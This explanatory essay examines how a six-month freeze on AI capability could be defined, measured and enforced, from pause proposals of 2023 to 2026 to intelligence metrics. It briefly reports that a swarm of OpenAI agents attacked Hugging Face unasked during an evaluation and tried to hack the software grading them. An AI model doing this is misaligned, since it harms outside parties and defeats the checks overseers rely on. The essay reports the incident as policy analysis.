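# A six-month freeze on AI cognitive ability: definition, measurement and enforcement

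## Calls to halt AI progress, 2023 to 2026

A capability freeze on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that lets people keep using AI systems but forbids anyone to make them more capable than they were on a set date. Under a six-month freeze, a hospital could keep using the model that drafts its letters, and the company behind the model could keep the servers running and fix faults. The company could not make the model more capable or replace it with a more capable one. The demand can be worded as "no further development in existing cognitive ability", a phrase with no known author.

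People have called for halts like this since 2023, mostly arguing that developers are improving AI faster than anyone is learning to control it. The proposals differ widely in what they would stop, and the differences are hard to see without a rough idea of where an AI system's ability comes from.

### Where the ability comes from

ChatGPT and Claude are each built around a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make a language model in stages. In the first and usually the largest, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions better. The result is called a base model, and its skills emerge as prediction improves rather than being programmed in.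 In an essay published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalled that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing. He added that it was far from clear beforehand that such abilities would appear when they did.

In the AI industry, "compute" means both computation and the chips that supply it. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication, and the number of FLOP in a training run is the usual measure of its size.

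Post-training follows pretraining and shapes what the base model does. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*, Pachocki told *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Human feedback can guide it through messier tasks but does not scale as well.

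Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dated OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, when researchers on a project called RLSlow got pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

Ability can increase without further training. A model that reasons in steps can take more of them, which uses more inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya, who worked on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, explained on a podcast of the investment firm Sequoia Capital that longer "thinking" lets the model solve harder problems. Ability can also increase through a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, a harness can let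 a model run a computer program it has written, read the error message and try again.

People disagree about whether the later steps add ability or only bring it out. Pachocki's November essay treats most of what follows pretraining as elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Results from a paper mentioned by The Decoder also suggest that reasoning training helps models apply what they know and gives them nothing new. Yet Pachocki also credits chain-of-thought reasoning with "a drastic increase in capabilities", and users did experience it as one. A rule about "existing" ability would have to specify whether it includes ability that has not yet been elicited. If it does, a developer could double what a model can get done without formally having developed any new ability.

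### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The letter called for every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit.

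*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) says the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. The letter also urged developers to make existing systems "more accurate" and more robust, which a strict freeze on ability might well prohibit.

In the FAQs, the institute's staff raised the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. They replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable, but it limits the size of training runs rather than the power of models, and the RLSlow results show how much progress it could miss. Those results arrived in mid-2023, within the six months that the letter asked for, and came from models that OpenAI had already pretrained, so a threshold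 on the size of runs could easily have allowed that work.

No major laboratory paused because of the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when it made the news, Fortune (2023) reported. By September, more than 30,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) then that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". According to ABS-CBN's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024), the big technology companies, including Musk's own, pressed forward and spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid falling behind.

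Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the 2023 pause for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so slowing down to study their alignment (whether a system pursues what its makers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

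If Amodei is right, a six-month freeze would be more useful now than it would have been then, because researchers would have capable and sometimes badly behaved models to examine. It still would not address Tegmark's problem. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but early in 2026 it loosened the promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports.

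### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic returned to the idea in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its development work it now hands to AI. If this trend continues far enough, it ends in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but did not ask for a pause. Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence at a given time, released or not. The company also conceded the main difficulty, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, replied that the premise was wrong and that self-improving software would not lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

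At the end of July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a public letter (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noting that it was to prepare for later, not to slow progress now.

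Some people who warned about AI did not want to slow it. Bill Gates published an essay in August warning of mass job losses, new weapons and harm to children's development. According to *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, he did not want development halted and proposed a tax on AI and robots, new regulatory frameworks and a class of jobs reserved for humans.

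Amodei's essay followed in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without anyone asking them to. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He ruled out a freeze, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

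On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill would stop development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department was staffed and had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, and one of its definitions of superintelligence is a system that exceeds human "cognitive performance" across most tasks. Existing products would remain available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats have since won the midterm elections.

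In early October, more than two dozen academics proposed a longer halt, in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the group, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* a pause in frontier training lasting perhaps ten years, during which people would keep using existing models.

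Two more essays appeared in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki proposed common limits on development, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not specify the first limit or a starting date. On the 30th, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar responded the same night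 that AI too powerful for humans to control needed to be banned.

Amodei's second essay also makes the bluntest case against a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. The first reason applies mainly to a halt that some countries could evade, so a freeze that bound China and could be verified there would largely answer it, but the other two reasons would remain. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but does not refute it.

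### Freeze, training pause, pacing and cap

Journalists use "pause", "freeze" and "slowdown" more or less interchangeably for all of this. The proposals actually restrict four different things.

| Rule | What it restricts | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability freeze | Any rise in AI ability above its level on a set date | On a fixed date, such as six months later | The Sanders–Casar halt on development comes nearest |
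| Training pause | A stated kind of training, whatever happens to ability | On a date or a condition | The 2023 letter of the Future of Life Institute |
| Pacing | The speed at which ability grows | No set end | The two essays by Amodei |
| Capability cap | Ability above a fixed ceiling, possibly higher than today's | When developers meet stated safety conditions | The common limits that Pachocki proposed for OpenAI and its rivals |

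The Sanders–Casar bill fits its row only loosely. It would halt development, which is an activity, until regulators were ready, and it sets no date for that. None of the proposals is purely a freeze on ability.

That may be because a pure freeze is the strictest of the four. It restricts a result, whereas a training pause restricts an act, so a company under a pause knows what to avoid. Suppose a company does no large training runs but gives an old model a better harness and more time to think, and the model can then do things that nobody had got out of it before. The company would have complied with a training pause but breached a freeze, even if the method was new or the gain was unexpected. Pacing would allow the same gain if it came slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and a cap would allow it below the ceiling.

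A freeze is looser than a training pause in one respect, because it does not forbid training itself. A company could in principle train a new model from scratch, perhaps a cheaper or safer one, provided it turned out no more capable than the best existing model. A training pause might forbid the same run on size alone. For large runs, however, this freedom is probably of little use. Developers could not say beforehand what GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be able to do, and Pachocki expects further surprises as prediction improves. A company that meant to obey a freeze would therefore have to avoid any run that might produce a more capable model.

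## What a freeze on ability would forbid

How much a company would have to give up under a freeze depends on the meaning of "no further development in existing cognitive ability". Almost every word in that phrase has two or three plausible meanings, and a developer could obey the rule under one while clearly breaking it under another. It is hard to define what makes an ability cognitive, but suppose for now that testers have done so and can score any AI system's general ability from 0 to 100.

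### The wording of the demand

"No further" implies a starting level, and could mean either that no AI anywhere may surpass the best AI of the start date or that no developer may surpass its own best. The difference matters a great deal to developers who are behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a six-month freeze held back only the world's best system, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would finish about one month behind. If it held every developer to its own level, they would still be seven months behind. The Future of Life Institute told critics in 2023 that six months was not long enough for others to catch up, which is true on Finke's figure by about one month. Followers might also slow down once the leaders had nothing newer for them to copy.

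A cap on capability can use human ability as its starting level instead of an AI's. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a cap presumably leaves room for a good deal of progress.

A freeze would forbid any rise in a system's score beyond a small margin. The margin is needed because scores vary a little from test to test and routine repairs can raise them slightly. Statisticians should set its size, but drafters have to decide which score to measure it from. If testers compare each version with the score at the start date, a margin of two points allows a rise of two points over the six months. If they compare each version with the one before, a company that releases a new version every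 month could gain twelve points without breaking the rule.

"Development" could mean creating an ability, discovering it or releasing it. Anthropic has already delayed several of these stages separately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and recently paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later models. In September, Elon Musk was talking only about release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

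It is harder to say whether a freeze would forbid discovering abilities that a model already has. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects OpenAI's coming models to have abilities that the company cannot yet name and may not be testing for. Researchers could therefore spend the freeze finding out what an unchanged model can do. People would then have more AI ability available at the end of the freeze than at the start, even though nobody had created anything new.

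"Existing" could cover only the systems that people can use, or also those inside laboratories. The best system in a laboratory may be well ahead of the best one on the market. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz examined figures OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict text, and found a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the company's next internal model. If the baseline includes unreleased models, a company could release one mid-freeze without breaching the rule, and every developer would have a reason to rush to finish a large training run before the start date. If the baseline excludes unreleased models but the rule still applies to them, the leading companies would be in breach on the first day. A model halfway through training on the start date exists only up to its last saved version.

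A freeze could define "ability" as that of a model alone or of the model together with its tools. The same figures suggest that this choice matters a great deal. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's base models hardly improved at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in that period, which could distort the comparison. But if he is even roughly right, a freeze on base models alone would have allowed almost all the improvements that users noticed in those years.

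### Four readings

These choices allow dozens of possible rules, and four are worth stating exactly. Let A(s) be the ability of system s, t the time since the freeze began, and m the margin. Let F(t) be the highest ability of any system existing at time t, released or not. Each rule applies from t = 0 until t = 6 months.

- World ceiling: F(t) ≤ F(0) + m. No system anywhere may be more capable than the best one of the start date, give or take the margin.
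- Developer ceiling: F_d(t) ≤ F_d(0) + m for every developer d, where F_d(t) is the ability of the best system that d has built.
- Release freeze: R(t) ≤ R(0) + m, where R(t) is the highest ability of any system available to users.
- Activity freeze: nobody performs any act on a fixed list. A does not appear in the rule at all.

Suppose the leading company sells a model that scores 74 and has an unreleased one that scores 80. Its rival's best model, also on sale, scores 65, and the freeze allows a margin of 2 points. Under a world ceiling, nobody may build a model that scores above 82. Under a developer ceiling, the leader may build a model that scores up to 82, but the rival's limit is 67. Under a release freeze, no model on the market may score above 76, but either company could build one that scores 95 if it did not release it.

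The developer ceiling is stricter than the world ceiling. If no company has risen more than m above its own starting point, the best system in the world cannot have risen more than m above the best starting point. But the rival could rise from 65 to 80, breaching only the developer ceiling, because the world's best score would not change. The leader could improve its product on sale from 74 to 82 without breaching either ceiling, because its unreleased model has already raised both.

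Under a developer ceiling, a company founded during the freeze would start with F_d(0) = 0 and would be allowed to build almost nothing. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' worry that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the biggest companies just as many others are trying to catch up. This worry applies most to a developer ceiling, which would fix the companies' ranking for six months. Under a world ceiling, companies behind the leaders could keep catching up.

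A release freeze would protect the public from new products but not from what a company does with unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, and they also tried to hack the software grading them, as Amodei recounts. A release freeze would not have stopped OpenAI from building or testing them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that could serve as a model for the activity freeze. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping frontier development. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and restrict research that raises general-purpose ability. People could still run existing systems, and developers could still do training runs that are small or aimed at narrow and safe domains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)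 describes a simpler version, the "Compute Pause Button", which would block only training runs above a critical amount of computation.

Everyone could obey a list like this while AI kept improving. Finke makes this point about a limit on training computation, which "will not pause AI development" because training data and algorithms get better too. Barnett would restrict research partly for this reason, and thinks some such restriction would be needed to restrain progress for more than a few months. A six-month freeze would probably need one.

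### Eight test cases

The table below applies the four readings to eight things that might happen during a freeze. Here, a system is a model plus its tools, memory and thinking time, and A(s) is a single overall score for what the system can do when prompted well. The activity freeze uses Barnett's list. From the third row on, the system is on sale and already the most capable in the world, and any gain is larger than the margin, though in the row on tuning the gain is in one skill only. A question mark means that another reasonable definition, or a slightly different version of the case, would reverse the verdict.

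| Case | World ceiling | Developer ceiling | Release freeze | Activity freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lagging laboratory catches up with the best product on the market | No breach | Breach | No breach | Breach? |
| A model finished before the start date, better than any on the market, goes on sale after it | No breach | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| A new prompt reveals an old ability | No breach? | No breach? | No breach? | No breach |
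| An old model gets better tools or more thinking time | Breach? | Breach? | Breach? | No breach? |
| A developer tunes a model for one skill | No breach? | No breach? | No breach? | No breach? |
| Safety training raises test scores | Breach? | Breach? | Breach? | No breach |
| A company runs ten times more copies | No breach? | No breach? | No breach? | No breach |
| A deployed system improves from stored memory | Breach? | Breach? | Breach? | No breach |

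The first two cases depend mainly on whose systems count. The other six depend on what A measures, and all their verdicts in the three columns that use A can be disputed.

A laboratory that catches up has usually done a large training run, which Barnett's list forbids. It might instead have used distillation, training a small model on a stronger one's answers, which could stay below the threshold. Whether catching up should count as a breach is a political question. The Indian Express reported that Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over China in the next three to five years so that both sides have more room to negotiate limits later. Presumably he would prefer a developer ceiling and the Chinese government would prefer a world ceiling.

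The likely dispute about the finished model is over what counts as "finished". Developers usually do a good deal of post-training between the end of pretraining and release. If a company spends three months of the freeze on post-training, the model it releases is no longer the one that existed on the start date. To prove that a model hasn't changed since that date, a company would need a dated copy.

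The argument against calling the new prompt a breach is that nobody has built anything, and it would be odd to punish a developer for a prompt that a customer might stumble on. The argument for calling it a breach is that people worry about what AI can be used to do, and the prompt has changed that. A fairly good practical test is to try the same prompt on a stored copy of the model from the start date. If the old copy does just as well, the testers scored it too low at the outset and should correct the record. Under a world ceiling, however, correcting F(0) from 80 to 85 would raise the ceiling by five points for everybody, and other developers could train new models to fill the gap. Drafters could avoid this by correcting the record for that one model and leaving the ceiling where it was.

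The stored copy of the old model is less useful for judging upgrades to tools and thinking time, because the old model would also do better with the new tools. Anyone who regards all these gains as elicitation will say that the model had the ability all along. Prompts and tools are also hard to separate, since a long prompt can contain an entire worked method. Barnett accepts that running models for longer raises their ability, and says that dangerous gains by this route might force governments to monitor use as well as training. Under a ceiling, these upgrades should probably count as a breach, at least when the developer itself makes them. Otherwise a freeze would miss the kind of progress that dominated 2023 to 2025. Under Barnett's list, whether an upgrade is a breach depends on whether the work behind it counts as research into general ability.

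Whether tuning a model for one skill breaks the freeze depends on how testers combine the scores. Suppose A is the average of 20 skills, and a developer raises one of them by 30 points. The average rises by 1.5, which is within a margin of 2. If the rule instead sets a ceiling for each skill, the same gain is a clear breach. Using an average is more sensible for a skill like reading X-rays, but it is reckless for breaking into computers because it allows the same large gain. Barnett's exception for narrow domains covers only safe ones, so someone would have to decide which domains are safe.

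A strict ceiling looks most perverse when applied to safety training. A developer who trains a model to stop inventing facts will probably raise its score on tests of knowledge. The 2023 letter encouraged work like this, and safety work is the main thing a freeze is supposed to make time for. But a ceiling applies to results whatever the developer's motive, and if safety training were exempt, companies would label a lot of other training as safety training. The best compromise seems to be a second, wider margin for registered safety work, which would allow some real gains in ability, but only up to a known amount.

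Running more copies does not change what any one copy can do. *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, madplay's blog post on an earlier essay, highlights Amodei's point that software can be duplicated almost instantly and run in parallel on a massive scale. This suggests that total AI labour could rise tenfold during a freeze without breaching it. Whether ability also rises depends on whether the copies work together. Suppose one copy completes a task 10% of the time and a program can check the answer. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who sees only the final answer is dealing with a much more capable system. In Amodei's account of the July attack, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, which suggests that the single agent is not always the right unit to measure. A reasonable rule would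 ignore copies that work separately for different customers but score a coordinated group as one system.

Stored memory raises the same problem even if the company does nothing. Many AI products can keep notes from earlier sessions and use them later. If the notes record one customer's filing habits, the product becomes more useful to that customer, but its general score doesn't change. If they record better ways of solving problems, and the software shares them among users, the system becomes more capable even though the model's weights don't change. Under a ceiling on the system's ability, the developer could comply only by limiting or wiping the memory. Under a rule that covered only the model, the developer would have no increase to account for.

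### The line-drawing objection

One could conclude from all this that the demand is too vague to be law. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 letter, makes this objection to a much simpler rule. It asks how large a system would have to be before the moratorium applied, which metric would measure its size, who would do the measuring, and whether anyone could write the rule without leaving loopholes. It also asks whether the moratorium would apply to related technologies that might let people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

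A freeze on ability does better than the 2023 proposal on the last of these, because a ceiling applies whatever method a developer uses to reach it. But choosing a metric is harder, because ability has no natural unit, while the operations in a training run can at least be counted.

The best reply is that governments regulate imprecise things all the time. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), submitted to a California working group on frontier AI, concedes that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but points out that government manages regardless in every other field. The working group's draft had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" (quoted in Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*). Drink-driving law is perhaps a closer parallel than speeding. Legislators want to keep impaired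 drivers off the road, but impairment is hard to define, so police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or blood and courts apply a numerical limit. The limit is a proxy for impairment, and some people who seem sober exceed it.

Weil and colleagues judge a proxy by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, whether a company can predict that the rule will apply to it, and whether the proxy stays accurate as technology changes. Measured ability tracks risk well and keeps up with change, but training computation is clearer and easier to measure. They therefore recommend using both, with computation as an initial filter and tests of ability as a complement.

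This reply deals with the complaint that any line would be arbitrary, but it is less convincing about loopholes. Drivers cannot make a car go faster while the speedometer shows the same reading, but AI developers have managed something like it, if models really did improve for almost three years while their base models barely changed. They would also have enormous commercial reasons to do it again. Drivers can also check their speed before they break the limit, while a developer learns a model's score only after training it, when the breach may be irreversible. Barnett argues that a developer could delete a model and still be unable to prove to other countries that every copy was gone, since the weights (the model's numbers) of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte.

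A ceiling alone would therefore often take effect too late, and a list of banned acts alone would miss anything its drafters had not thought of. Using both looks more workable. Companies would know from the list what to avoid, and the ceiling would cover gains made in any other way. If a company exceeded the ceiling without doing anything on the list, the rules could require it to withdraw the improvement without penalty, so that companies would not be punished for gains they did not expect.

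### What the text must specify

Drafters could settle most of the disputes in the table by fixing six things before the start date.

1. The unit. They have to choose between the model alone and the model with its tools, memory and thinking time, and say when a group of cooperating copies counts as one system. They also have to choose between a single overall score and extra ceilings for a few dangerous skills.
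2. The baseline date, and whether the baseline is the world's best system or each developer's own. A long gap between the announcement and the start would give everyone time to rush out stronger models.
3. The registered systems. Each developer would list what it has on the start date, including unreleased and half-trained models, and deposit a sealed copy of each with its software. Anything missing from the register would count as new.
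4. The margin, always measured from the start date. If safety training gets a wider one, the text should give its size too.
5. The exemptions, such as security repairs and harmless specialist tuning. Weil and colleagues note that a company might certify its own exemption, or might need approval from an outside body or a regulator. Self-certification would be risky here. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it means "for real".
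6. Who decides doubtful cases, and how fast. Recent proposals are weakest here. Pachocki's does not say who would verify that developers had met the safety milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), and Mowshowitz asks who would judge whether the risk reports in Amodei's plan were good enough. Speed matters more for a freeze than for a permanent law, because a ruling that takes three months uses up half of the term.

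## What counts as cognitive ability

Any ceiling on ability needs the overall score A(s), so drafters have to decide which abilities to include and how much each counts. Psychologists have argued over these questions for more than a century, and AI researchers have since added their own definitions.

A freeze needs a score that testers can calculate from real tests, that stays constant unless the system changes, and that rises when the system can do more. Few definitions meet all these conditions, mostly because they were designed for other purposes.

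### Intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying quantity, g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that studies since then have usually found that one factor accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (the spread) in people's scores. Such a factor is a weighted combination of test scores, and statisticians choose the weights to capture as much of the difference between people as possible.

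Later psychologists put g at the top of a hierarchy. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern IQ tests follow, g is above broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed, with dozens of narrow abilities below those.

Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real mental ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a general ability if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small skills. If he was right, g is only a summary, and freezing it would require freezing the skills it summarises. The best evidence that g is more than a product of the particular tests used is that separately constructed sets of tests give values of g that correlate above 0.95.

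An IQ score also ranks a person against other people, whose average test designers set at 100. If models were scored against each other in this way, a model's IQ would fall whenever the other models improved. A ceiling needs a fixed scale, so CHC's list of abilities is more useful to drafters than IQ scores are.

### Definitions for machines

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most general definition in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as success at reaching goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π by

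Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

An environment is any program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

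Nobody can calculate this score. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, and there is no general way to tell which of them will run forever. The length also depends on the programming language, so the formula does not settle the argument about weights. Even an approximation would work poorly for a freeze. A hospital or a computer network takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an ability useful in only one such place would add less than 2^(−100) to the score.

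François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher for mastering harder tasks and lower for needing more built-in knowledge and practice to do so. On this definition, a program that learns a game from ten examples is more intelligent than one that needs ten million to play equally well. As Krakauer summarises the argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

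This distinction is sensible, but a freeze on intelligence as Chollet defines it would have odd results. A developer could train a model on every known computer attack until it was the best hacker in the world, and the model might not count as any more intelligent, because its skill came from practice. Another developer could breach the freeze with a small, weak model that learned unusually fast. People who want a freeze mostly worry about what systems can do, however they learned to do it, so skill seems the better thing to measure. Learning speed still belongs on the list, since a fast learner can pick up skills in use that it lacked when tested.

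*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to score AI in ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
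| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score is practical, since anyone can set the tasks and mark the answers. It works less well as a ceiling because the marks stop at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor could go from calculus to original research without scoring higher. A freeze could keep the ten headings but would need much harder tests.

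Google DeepMind's scales also have an upper limit. Its 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* graded systems by how well and how broadly they perform, from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) and "expert" (the 90th percentile) to "superhuman". A system could climb from the 50th percentile to the 89th without changing grade. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a finer profile of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each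 faculty. A system that beats everyone in the sample cannot score any higher. The researchers also found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a freeze that started soon could not use the full profile.

Human categories of ability may not fit machines. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found that summarising and common-sense reasoning did not behave as stable abilities in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

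### One factor or several

Which abilities are listed would matter much less if all abilities rose and fell together, because one number could then represent them all and any reasonable weights would give the same result. Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI abilities by treating models as exam-takers and benchmarks (standard AI tests) as exams. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) cautions that this analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive.

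Early studies disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of the DeepMind profile, found three, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists as language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found only one, and newer studies have mostly supported their result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Krakauer compiled his mainly from developers' reports.

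| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor | Factors retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance that tests share | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 1 |

Zhu's sample consists of 96 configurations, so a model can appear several times at different settings of reasoning effort. The four of Zhu's 12 tests that imitate paid professional or agentic work did not form a separate factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though up to three factors passed the usual statistical check. Researchers who use a more lenient check find more factors. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that recovered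 eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Tests agree partly because later models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Krakauer removed the time trend, his own factor shrank from 90% to 77%. He also found that the factor had weakened, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. He thinks developers had begun to specialise, but he had only seven models from each period.

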